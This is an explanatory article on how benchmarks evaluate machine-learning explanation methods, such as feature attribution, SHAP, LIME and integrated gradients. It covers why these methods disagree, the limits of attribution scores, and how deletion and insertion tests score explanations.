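# How to evaluate explanation methods for machine learning models with benchmarks

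## What explanation methods produce and what a benchmark does with them

An explanation method takes a trained machine learning model, and usually one input to it, and returns something meant to show why the model behaves as it does. Neural networks learn millions of numerical parameters from data, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from them. Explanation methods give people something easier to inspect, such as a heat map over a photograph, a list of weighted words or a diagram of part of the network. To compare the dozens of methods that exist, researchers build benchmarks, in which they run several methods on the same models and cases and score the results.

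Benchmarks for models usually have an answer key. In image classification, for example, people label each photograph "dog" or "cat", and the score is the share of photographs the model labels correctly. Explanations rarely come with such a key, because nobody knows in advance why a network answered "dog". Much of the work in building a benchmark for explanations goes into finding a substitute for the key.

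### Feature attribution

The best-known kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a score for its importance to one output. The model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number $f(x)$, such as its score for the class "dog". The method returns a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one score per feature. Usually, a positive score means the feature raised the output and a negative score means the feature lowered it. For images, the scores form a picture called a saliency map.

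Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give an example of how such scores are useful. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. When they ran an attribution method on one of its predictions, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set that no one could have detected from its accuracy alone.

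Methods differ in how they compute $\phi$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the main ones in a single notation, which makes the differences easy to see. The simplest score is the gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes very slightly and everything else stays put. Many saliency maps show only its absolute value, which hides whether a pixel counted for or against the output. A close relative, gradient times input, multiplies the rate by the feature's own value:

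$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Both scores fail where the model's output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-feature model whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a starting input $x'$ to the actual input:

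$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The starting input, which papers usually call the baseline, holds a replacement value for every feature, such as black for every pixel. In the one-feature example, with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations instead of one.

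Occlusion needs no gradients. It swaps one feature for its replacement value and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

People usually cover images one patch at a time. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tried grey patches of several sizes on one photograph, and only the bigger patches produced a map that centred on the main subject.

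LIME, the method behind the newsgroup example, covers many parts at once. It cuts the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and switches random subsets of them off. It then runs the model on each altered copy $z$ and fits a simple model $g$, normally a linear one with few terms, to the outputs:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

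Here $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which pieces the copy keeps, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. LIME and occlusion are black-box methods because they use only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas the gradient methods are white-box and need access to the network. LIME's choice of pieces also limits what it can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of patches can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

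Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, $N$ is the set of all $d$ of them, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula gives the average change in the model's output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Suppose the model returns the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3), and absent features count as zero. Adding either feature first leaves the output at 0, and adding the other raises it to 1, so each feature gets one half when the two orders are averaged. Integrated gradients, with the same input and starting point, gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, because it is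 the smaller number all along the straight line from the starting point to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley values into the widely used tool SHAP by defining $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. They showed that, for a given $v$, only one set of additive scores meets three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, missing features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change in the model makes that feature contribute more. Exact computation needs the value of all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, which becomes impractical beyond about 20 features, so software estimates the scores from samples.

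Grad-CAM is built for image networks of the convolutional type, whose layers turn a picture into a stack of coarse grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each responding to some visual pattern. For a class $c$ it computes

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each grid gets a weight according to how strongly the class score responds to it on average, and the software stretches the weighted sum to the size of the photograph. The result shows regions rather than pixels, and its values do not in general add up to the output.

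### One linear model, three sets of scores

A model simple enough to check by hand shows how far apart correct computations can land. Ancona and colleagues imagine a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

An investor puts 1,000 into the first investment and 50 into the second, while the average investor puts in 900 and 10. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

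| Method | Score for investment 1 | Score for investment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 1,050 | 500 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 1,050 | 500 |
| Occlusion, replacing with zero | 1,050 | 500 |
| SHAP, relative to the average investor | 105 | 400 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they apply to different questions. The gradient shows where the next unit of money should go, which is the second investment. Most of the predicted 1,550 comes from the first investment. The second investment is the main reason this person's forecast is 505 higher than the average investor's.

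The same split appears in less artificial settings. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos. Because they knew the equations, they could work out correct explanations of the system. No single set of scores was right for every method, so they had to derive one reference for gradients and separate ones for the other methods.

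### Explanations of other kinds

Feature attribution scores the parts of an existing input, while feature synthesis constructs new inputs that trigger a chosen behaviour. A typical synthesis method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until an output or a unit inside the network responds strongly. This can work even when no available data set contains the trigger, which is useful when looking for a flaw that nobody has seen yet.

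Several newer tools examine the internals of language models, which produce text by predicting one piece of a word at a time. The logit lens feeds a middle layer's activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) directly into the model's final step to show which words it would predict if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few entries, or features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a topic or a language. Circuit tracing graphs how features like these influence one another between a prompt and an output.

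### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for any kind of explanation needs both trained models to explain and a set of test cases, which are the inputs or behaviours that each method has to account for. The benchmark compares configurations, each of which is an explanation method with all its settings fixed. LIME with 5,000 altered copies and grey patches is one configuration, and LIME with 500 copies and black patches is another. The two may well produce different maps of the same photograph.

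The benchmark then compares each explanation with a reference answer, which might be a region that a person has outlined, a rule that the builders planted in the model, or the change in the model's output when someone deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest. It gives each comparison a score, such as the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline. Finally, it summarizes thousands of scores in a ranking, a table or a list of failures.

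Benchmarks differ most in the reference answer they use. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to score explanations without human subjects, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 sources, scores explanations against an expected answer on annotated or artificial data sets. Another 75 sources use the explanation to choose how to alter the input, then measure how the prediction changes. Few of the 41 groups include a threshold for a good explanation, so a score of 0.7 may mean little without another method's score on the same test.

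### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. For the newsgroup classifier, a faithful explanation was implausible. "Posting" and "Host" look like absurd reasons for filing a message under atheism, but the classifier relied heavily on them. A method that highlighted "God" and "church" instead would have looked far more convincing, but it would have misled people about how the classifier worked.

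Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with judging heat maps by eye using a photograph that a network labels "bird". If the map highlights an unexpected region, the network may be relying on the wrong features, or the network may be sound and the map wrong. A person looking at the map cannot tell which. A map that looks sensible is no more trustworthy, because a faulty method can produce one for a flawed model.

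A benchmark that uses a person's outline of the bird as its reference answer measures plausibility, unless its builders have independent reason to believe that the network uses only the bird. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their method also scored pixels on the leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and the leaf may have contributed to the label. They reported that no empirical test they could think of separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the data, so they argued from axioms such as completeness. But completeness allows more than one answer. In the example of the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy it but divide the credit differently.

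### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations into types that most later work has kept. In one type, application-grounded tests, real users do a real task. If a tool is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the test measures whether doctors diagnose it better with the tool. A useful comparison is how much an explanation written by another person would help them. These tests give the strongest evidence and cost the most to run.

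Human-grounded tests still use people but simplify the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or say what change to the input would change the output. Picking the better explanation mostly measures plausibility, while predicting the output is hard to do well unless the explanation carries true information about the model.

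Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and instead use a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these tests most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or explanation being tested. They also allowed them for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They listed the question of which stand-ins suit which real tasks as an open problem.

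Nine years later, most researchers do not follow the recommended order. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), surveyed 617 explainability papers from ICML and two comparable conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. It dates the papers to 2023 and 2024, although its appendix also includes ICLR 2025. Some 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% ran a user study. These figures come from a language model's answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, which agreed with human readers on 88% of 25 spot checks. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of that size could not explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

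The same team questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a project. Feature attribution was by far the most common choice, at 70.6%, although only 18% of the surveyed papers were mainly about it. More respondents chose a method for its ease of use or good documentation (52.9%) than for its rigorous research backing (29.4%). Of the respondents, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not checked correctness or assumed it because the explanation matched their expectations. The sample is small and about seven in ten worked in academia, so the results probably describe research groups better than companies. Most respondents found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, but this is hard to interpret when so many did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

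Moshkovitz and colleagues want each evaluation to state the task, the people it serves and what would count as success. They also want evaluators to justify automated scores by showing that they predict how well people do on that task. They do not conclude that the field needs one universal benchmark.

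## Deciding which question the benchmark asks

Benchmark builders need to decide which question the benchmark should answer before they pick models, test cases or scores. Explanation methods often give different results because they compute different quantities, as they did for the two investments. If a test is designed for one quantity, a method that correctly computes another will get a lower score.

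### A model with two features

An AND model and an OR model each take two features, which can be 0 or 1. The AND model outputs 1 only when both features are 1, and the OR model outputs 1 when at least one of them is. At the input (1, 1), both models output 1. The replacement value is zero.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time. In the AND model, removing either feature drops the output to 0, so each feature scores 1. In the OR model, the remaining feature keeps the output at 1, so each feature scores 0.

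A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that feature, taken over the two possible orders. In the AND model, adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second raises the output to 1. In the OR model, adding the first raises the output to 1 and adding the second changes nothing. Each feature comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is one half in both models.

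| Model | Effect of a feature added first | Effect of a feature added last (occlusion) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

All of these numbers are correct. Occlusion shows whether the output would have fallen without the feature. Shapley values divide the total change of 1 between the features, while occlusion scores add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. But the Shapley values are the same for both models, so they don't show whether the model needed both features or only one.

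The question a benchmark asks can determine which method does best. Suppose a benchmark compares each feature's score with the fall in output when only that feature is deleted. Occlusion gets a perfect result by definition, and Shapley values are off by one half every time. If the benchmark instead requires the scores to add up to the total change in output, Shapley values pass and occlusion fails.

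### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One recalled two explanations of a loan denial that gave bankruptcy opposite signs.

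The team turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}(E_a, k) \cap \text{top}(E_b, k)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

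These measures record differences between explanations, and two explanations can differ even when both are correct. For the investor in the previous section, the gradient scores were 1.05 and 10, while integrated gradients gave 1,050 and 500. Both sets of scores are correct. With $k = 2$, their feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, but their rank agreement is 0 and their rank correlation is −1.

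Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. One of their four data sets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the team compared the top five of the seven features, and two random lists of that length would share 71% of their entries on average.

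Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Too few samples cannot explain much of this disagreement, because the team used either enough that adding more hardly changed the scores or far more than earlier work recommended. The team suggests that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods produce different false explanations. That may be part of the cause, but their results on tabular data suggest that the methods also disagree because they measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity to small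 changes, consistently agreed with each other. So did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which both estimate how much a feature's value contributed to the output. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of their responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation fitted their intuition. One participant did refer to what a method computes, seeing "no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally".

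In the paper, 12 of the 14 practitioners (86%) who said they met disagreements in their daily work resolved them with arbitrary rules or did not know how to. Seven of the 12 had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no approach. The other two practitioners proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more. This may reduce confusion for users, but it changes the model, so it does not help in judging explanations of a model that already exists. Greater agreement also does not show that the explanations are right.

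### Which disagreements are informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only if the methods share four choices. The first is the value function, which defines the model's output when only some features are known. The others are the replacement value, the path from the starting input to the actual one, and the distribution from which a method draws altered copies of the input. Otherwise, the disagreement may come from the choices instead of the model.

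The value function matters most when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, and the second feature is always a copy of the first. Both average 0, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. If we fill in absent features with values drawn independently of the known ones, the first feature gets a Shapley value of 1 and the second gets 0, because the model never uses the second. If we instead take the expected output given the known features, each gets one half, because knowing the second feature reveals the first. An auditor needs the first calculation to find out whether a model uses a column, and the second to find out whether the column carries information that predicts the output.

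The choice of replacement value has a similar effect. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how different ways of altering radar images affect explanations of flood detection. With a constant replacement value, regions that already match it can get low scores even when they matter. Smooth water looks dark in radar images, so replacing regions with black could hide the importance of the flooded areas. The paper treats this partly as an opportunity, since different replacement values can help answer different scientific questions.

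For anyone who finds two methods in disagreement, Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and use the same units as features. Scores for pixels and scores for regions are not comparable, and neither are scores for a probability and for the raw value behind it.
2. Compare the value functions and replacement values.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger budget.
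4. Report a substantive disagreement only if it survives these checks.

The protocol is useful, but the principle behind it is too strict. Occlusion and Shapley values give different scores for AND and OR even with the same value function and replacement value, because they combine the value function's outputs differently. This difference is informative, since anyone who knows both formulas can use the two sets of scores together to tell the AND model from the OR model. A benchmark can compare methods that compute different things, as long as its builders state what each one computes and do not treat the difference as an error.

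### What the scores cannot guarantee

Even a correctly computed score may not answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the adding-up property from the previous section. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores.

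A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the starting input be 0 and the actual input be 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the starting input and 1 at the actual input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a slight increase in the feature would raise model A's output and lower model B's, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

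The theorem covers the general case, in which someone uses only the attribution scores to choose between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near an input. There are two success rates, one for when the first hypothesis is true and one for when the second is. A person who ignores the scores and picks the first hypothesis with probability $p$ has success rates of $p$ and $1 - p$, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a higher sum if the class of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, the class has to include models that behave in opposite ways near the input but differ elsewhere in ways that make their scores the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

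This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP usually misleads people about the networks they actually train. A benchmark could reasonably measure how often it does. The result also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient does describe very local effects, such as what a tiny increase in a feature would do. For linear models the problem disappears, because the slope is the same everywhere.

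For other questions, the paper recommends testing the model directly. A lender who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would change a decision can find out by running the model on many altered applications. This takes little compute for a small model but can take a lot for a large one. Direct testing also requires knowing which question to ask, so someone looking for an unknown flaw may still need an explanation method to suggest where to look.

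The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores, and it would hold even if all complete and linear methods agreed perfectly. Secondary accounts sometimes misstate it, as when Sarpong and Commey summarize it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. But integrated gradients is both complete and linear, so those two properties do not conflict.

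### The case for starting from a use

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) complain that many researchers present an explanation method without saying what anyone would use it for. These researchers typically say that models are opaque, introduce some mathematics, show attractive pictures and then beat other methods, often meant for other purposes, on a benchmark they invented themselves. Freiesleben and König call such benchmarks "advertisement space".

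Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision, can serve conflicting purposes. If a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to do next, the explanation should leave out age, because nobody can become younger. If the applicant wants to contest the decision, age may be the most important thing to include. A benchmark that rewards short, actionable advice would penalize the explanation that exposes age discrimination.

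Freiesleben and König see two ways to cope with the lack of an answer key. Researchers could give up on benchmarks and evaluate explanations qualitatively, or they could define each benchmark by a purpose and score how well the explanations serve that purpose. The second option does not always require experiments with people. If the purpose is to estimate a specific quantity, researchers can score methods on speed and accuracy.

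They also say that explanation methods cannot be wrong, since each correctly describes some aspect of the model. This is true of the formulas, but benchmarks can still detect when software estimates a formula badly or when a paper makes a false claim about what the formula reveals.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing explanations to statistics such as the mean of a data set. Both reduce something complicated to a few numbers and need an interpretation that connects those numbers to a question people have. Bordt et al. think attribution methods mostly lack such an interpretation. These methods are all meant to show which features are "important", but their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

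Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the idea of a purpose precise with decision theory. They describe a task as a choice of action $a$ when the state of the world $\theta$ is uncertain, such as whether a borrower will repay. A scoring rule $S(a, \theta)$ gives the value of each action in each state. Before testing an explanation, researchers can calculate how much information about individual cases could improve decisions at all:

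$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[S(a,\theta) \mid x\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[S(a,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of a decision-maker who sees the features $x$ of each case and uses them perfectly. The second is the score from the best single action applied to every case.

Suppose 80% of applicants repay their loans and a correct decision scores 1. Approving everyone scores 0.80. If perfect use of the application forms would score 0.82, then $V$ is only 0.02. An explanation computed from those forms cannot raise a loan officer's score above 0.82 unless the officer knows something not on the forms. Officers who score 0.70 without explanations could improve by up to 0.12, but they could gain 0.10 of that by approving everyone. This would be a poor task for comparing explanation methods, because even a perfect method could add little beyond approving everyone.

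Jessica Hullman points out in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the work, that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction contains no new information about the borrower, so it is worthless to the ideal decision-maker. Its value for real people is in helping them use information they already have but cannot fully extract.

The framework therefore includes two further quantities. The complementary value is the gain to an ideal decision-maker who starts with only the human judgments and then also gets the features. If it is small, people already use most of the useful information in the features. The behavioural value is the effect of showing people the explanation, which researchers measure in a randomized experiment. Hullman recommends checking $V$ and the complementary value first, and running the experiment only if both are high. Researchers can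 then compare the measured effect with the limits, because a gain of 0.01 is much more impressive when the limit is 0.02 than when it is 0.30.

The same reasoning can show limits on what an explanation reveals about the model itself. In the one-feature example, models A and B get identical scores, so if both models are equally likely, someone who sees only the score can identify the model correctly at most half the time.

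The scoring rule is the weak point because it may leave out things that people care about. A reader of the blog post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against a physics degree because she would probably regret it. The counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, and some students might enrol out of indignation. The explanation has made their decisions worse by the counsellor's measure, but the students may disagree. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the formal decision problem is wrong.

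### Testing general properties first

Some people would not start with a particular use. The developer of a general software library cannot foresee all of its users, and some defects would ruin an explanation for almost any of them. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that each method must first be robust on its own, which means giving consistent explanations in distinct but relevantly similar cases. Agreement between methods counts as evidence only if the methods are robust, and even robust methods need further support, since consistency alone does not make an explanation trustworthy. Bordt and colleagues insist on interpretation, but they also accept that studying a method's mathematical properties can be useful, as it is in statistics.

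A benchmark can measure many properties of explanations. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues sort 41 groups of metrics by seven desirable properties, by the type of explanation each applies to, and by how much context the evaluation needs.

| Property | A question that a benchmark could ask |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | Is the explanation short enough to use? |
| Plausibility | Does it match what people expect? |
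| Coverage | How many of the relevant cases does it apply to? |
| Fidelity | Does it match what the model does? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Consistency | Does a repeat run give the same explanation? |
| Efficiency | How much time and computation does it take? |

But most of these depend on how the explanation will be used. Continuity, for example, can be a problem when the purpose is advice. Imagine an applicant who could win approval either by earning slightly more or by borrowing slightly less, with both changes equally small. A tiny difference in the application can then switch the best advice from one to the other, but a continuous explanation changes only gradually. Mathematicians have proved that no attribution method can always be both robust to small changes in the input and sensitive to what a person could do to get a different decision.

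Fidelity is no simpler, since both occlusion and Shapley values can be considered faithful to the AND and OR models, and different metrics called "fidelity" can rank methods differently. There is not even a general answer to whether a feature with no statistical link to the target deserves credit, since such a feature can still help a model by cancelling out noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that popular methods credit these "suppressor variables".

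General tests are therefore best for screening. Evaluators can reject a method that gives wildly different results on each run, or that ignores the model, without first deciding on a use. For methods that pass, a better score on continuity or parsimony is an advantage only if some user needs that property.

### Writing the question in one sentence

Builders can put these ideas into practice by writing the benchmark's question as a single sentence that an experiment could answer with "no". Five steps lead to it:

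1. Name the person who will use the explanation and the decision they have to make. If the purpose is to estimate a quantity, name the quantity instead.
2. Specify the models, the output to explain, what counts as a feature and what it means for a feature to be absent.
3. Say what the right answer is and how the builders will know it without relying on the methods under test.
4. Check that an explanation could make a difference. Estimate how well an ideal user would do, and find out whether direct tests of the model would answer the question more cheaply.
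5. Choose a simple alternative to compare against, and decide how large an improvement would matter.

"Which attribution method explains text classifiers best?" is a bad question for a benchmark. It isn't tied to a particular user, it has no right answer, and the benchmark's builders could make almost any method win by choosing a suitable metric.

A better question uses the newsgroup classifier from the previous section: "Does seeing the ten highest-scoring words in each of 20 posts make developers at least ten percentage points more likely to judge correctly whether the classifier relies on message headers, compared with seeing only the posts and predictions?" The builders can count a classifier as relying on headers if deleting the whole header changes its answer for a set share of posts. They can then prepare some classifiers that rely on headers and some that don't. They should not hint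 to the developers where to look, because anyone who already suspected the headers could settle the question quickly with direct tests.

A question this specific also makes clear which differences between methods matter. Suppose either "Posting" or "Host" is enough for the classifier to predict "atheism", as in the OR model. Occluding one word at a time then gives both words a score near zero. Those scores are correct, but this benchmark counts them as a failure because developers who relied on them could miss the headers.

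## Scoring explanations by removing features

A removal test takes its reference answer from the model itself. If an explanation has found the features that matter most to an output, replacing those features should change the output quickly. The test needs no human labels and works on any trained model. It has four steps:

1. Rank the features of an input by their scores in the explanation.
2. Put a replacement value in place of the top-ranked feature, then the next one, and so on until none is left.
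3. Record the model's output after each replacement.
4. Plot the outputs against the number of replaced features and calculate the area under the curve.

Let $y_0$ be the original output and $y_k$ the output after replacing the top $k$ of $d$ features. The area is

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{y_{k-1} + y_k}{2}$$

This version of the test is called deletion. A small area is good, because it means the output fell early. Insertion instead starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the real features, beginning with the top-ranked one. A large area is good here, because it means the output recovered early.

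### Where the scores come from

Deletion developed from pixel flipping, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) used in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They flipped the pixels of handwritten digits in the order of their scores. In one experiment on images of a 3, they first flipped the pixels that counted most against the label 8. After enough flips, the classifier labelled the 3s as 8s.

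In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the idea to colour photographs, altering regions instead of single pixels. They compared three kinds of heat map on three large image collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, performed best. All five researchers had also worked on the paper that introduced that method.

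*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion metrics under those names, along with an attribution method also called RISE. The method runs the model on many randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. On the paper's example photograph of a goldfish, RISE had the smallest area under the deletion curve of the methods plotted.

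Deletion and insertion favour different maps. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, point out that a map with a few sharp peaks helps in deletion because it makes the output drop fast, while a more spread-out map helps in insertion because it restores useful context along with the main object. When they made their own maps finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. They prefer deletion because it starts from the real image rather than an arbitrary blank one.

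Research on text uses two related scores, which come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models. An explanation here is a set of highlighted words $e$ in a text $x$, and $f$ is the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the whole text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the highlighted words are gone. Sufficiency compares the confidence on the highlighted words alone with the confidence on the whole text:

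$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x)$$

The definition of sufficiency used here follows *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), so higher is better for both scores. ERASER defines sufficiency with the opposite sign. Suppose a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, 40% confident without the highlighted words, and 65% confident with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05.

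### A linear model with two winners

The choice of replacement value can decide which method wins, even for a model simple enough to work out by hand. Take

$$f = 4a + b + 2c \quad \text{at} \quad a = 0.5,\; b = 3,\; c = 0.5$$

The output is 6. The gradient gives features a, b and c scores of 4, 1 and 2, so it ranks them a, c, b. Gradient times input gives them 2, 3 and 1, for a ranking of b, a, c. The table shows the deletion results for both rankings, first when removing a feature means setting it to zero and then when it means lowering it by 1.

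| Method and order | Outputs, setting to zero | Area | Outputs, lowering by 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (b, a, c) | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 7 | 6, 5, 1, −1 | 8.5 |
| Gradient (a, c, b) | 6, 4, 3, 0 | 10 | 6, 2, 0, −1 | 4.5 |

Gradient times input wins when removing a feature means setting it to zero, because this lowers the model's output by exactly the feature's gradient-times-input score. The gradient wins when removal means lowering the feature by 1, because this lowers the output by the feature's gradient. The model and the explanations are the same in both cases, so the different winners come from the choice of removal.

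Insertion gives the same two winners. Starting from zeros, gradient times input has an area of 11 and the gradient has an area of 8. Starting from the lowered values, gradient times input has an area of 6.5 and the gradient has an area of 10.5.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, state two general results of this kind for linear models. When removed features are set to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the features identically and get the best possible deletion score. The drop from the first removal lowers every later point on the curve, so the best order starts with the feature that causes the largest drop. When removal means adding random noise, they say the best methods are the gradient and SmoothGrad. They add that the same methods are optimal for insertion.

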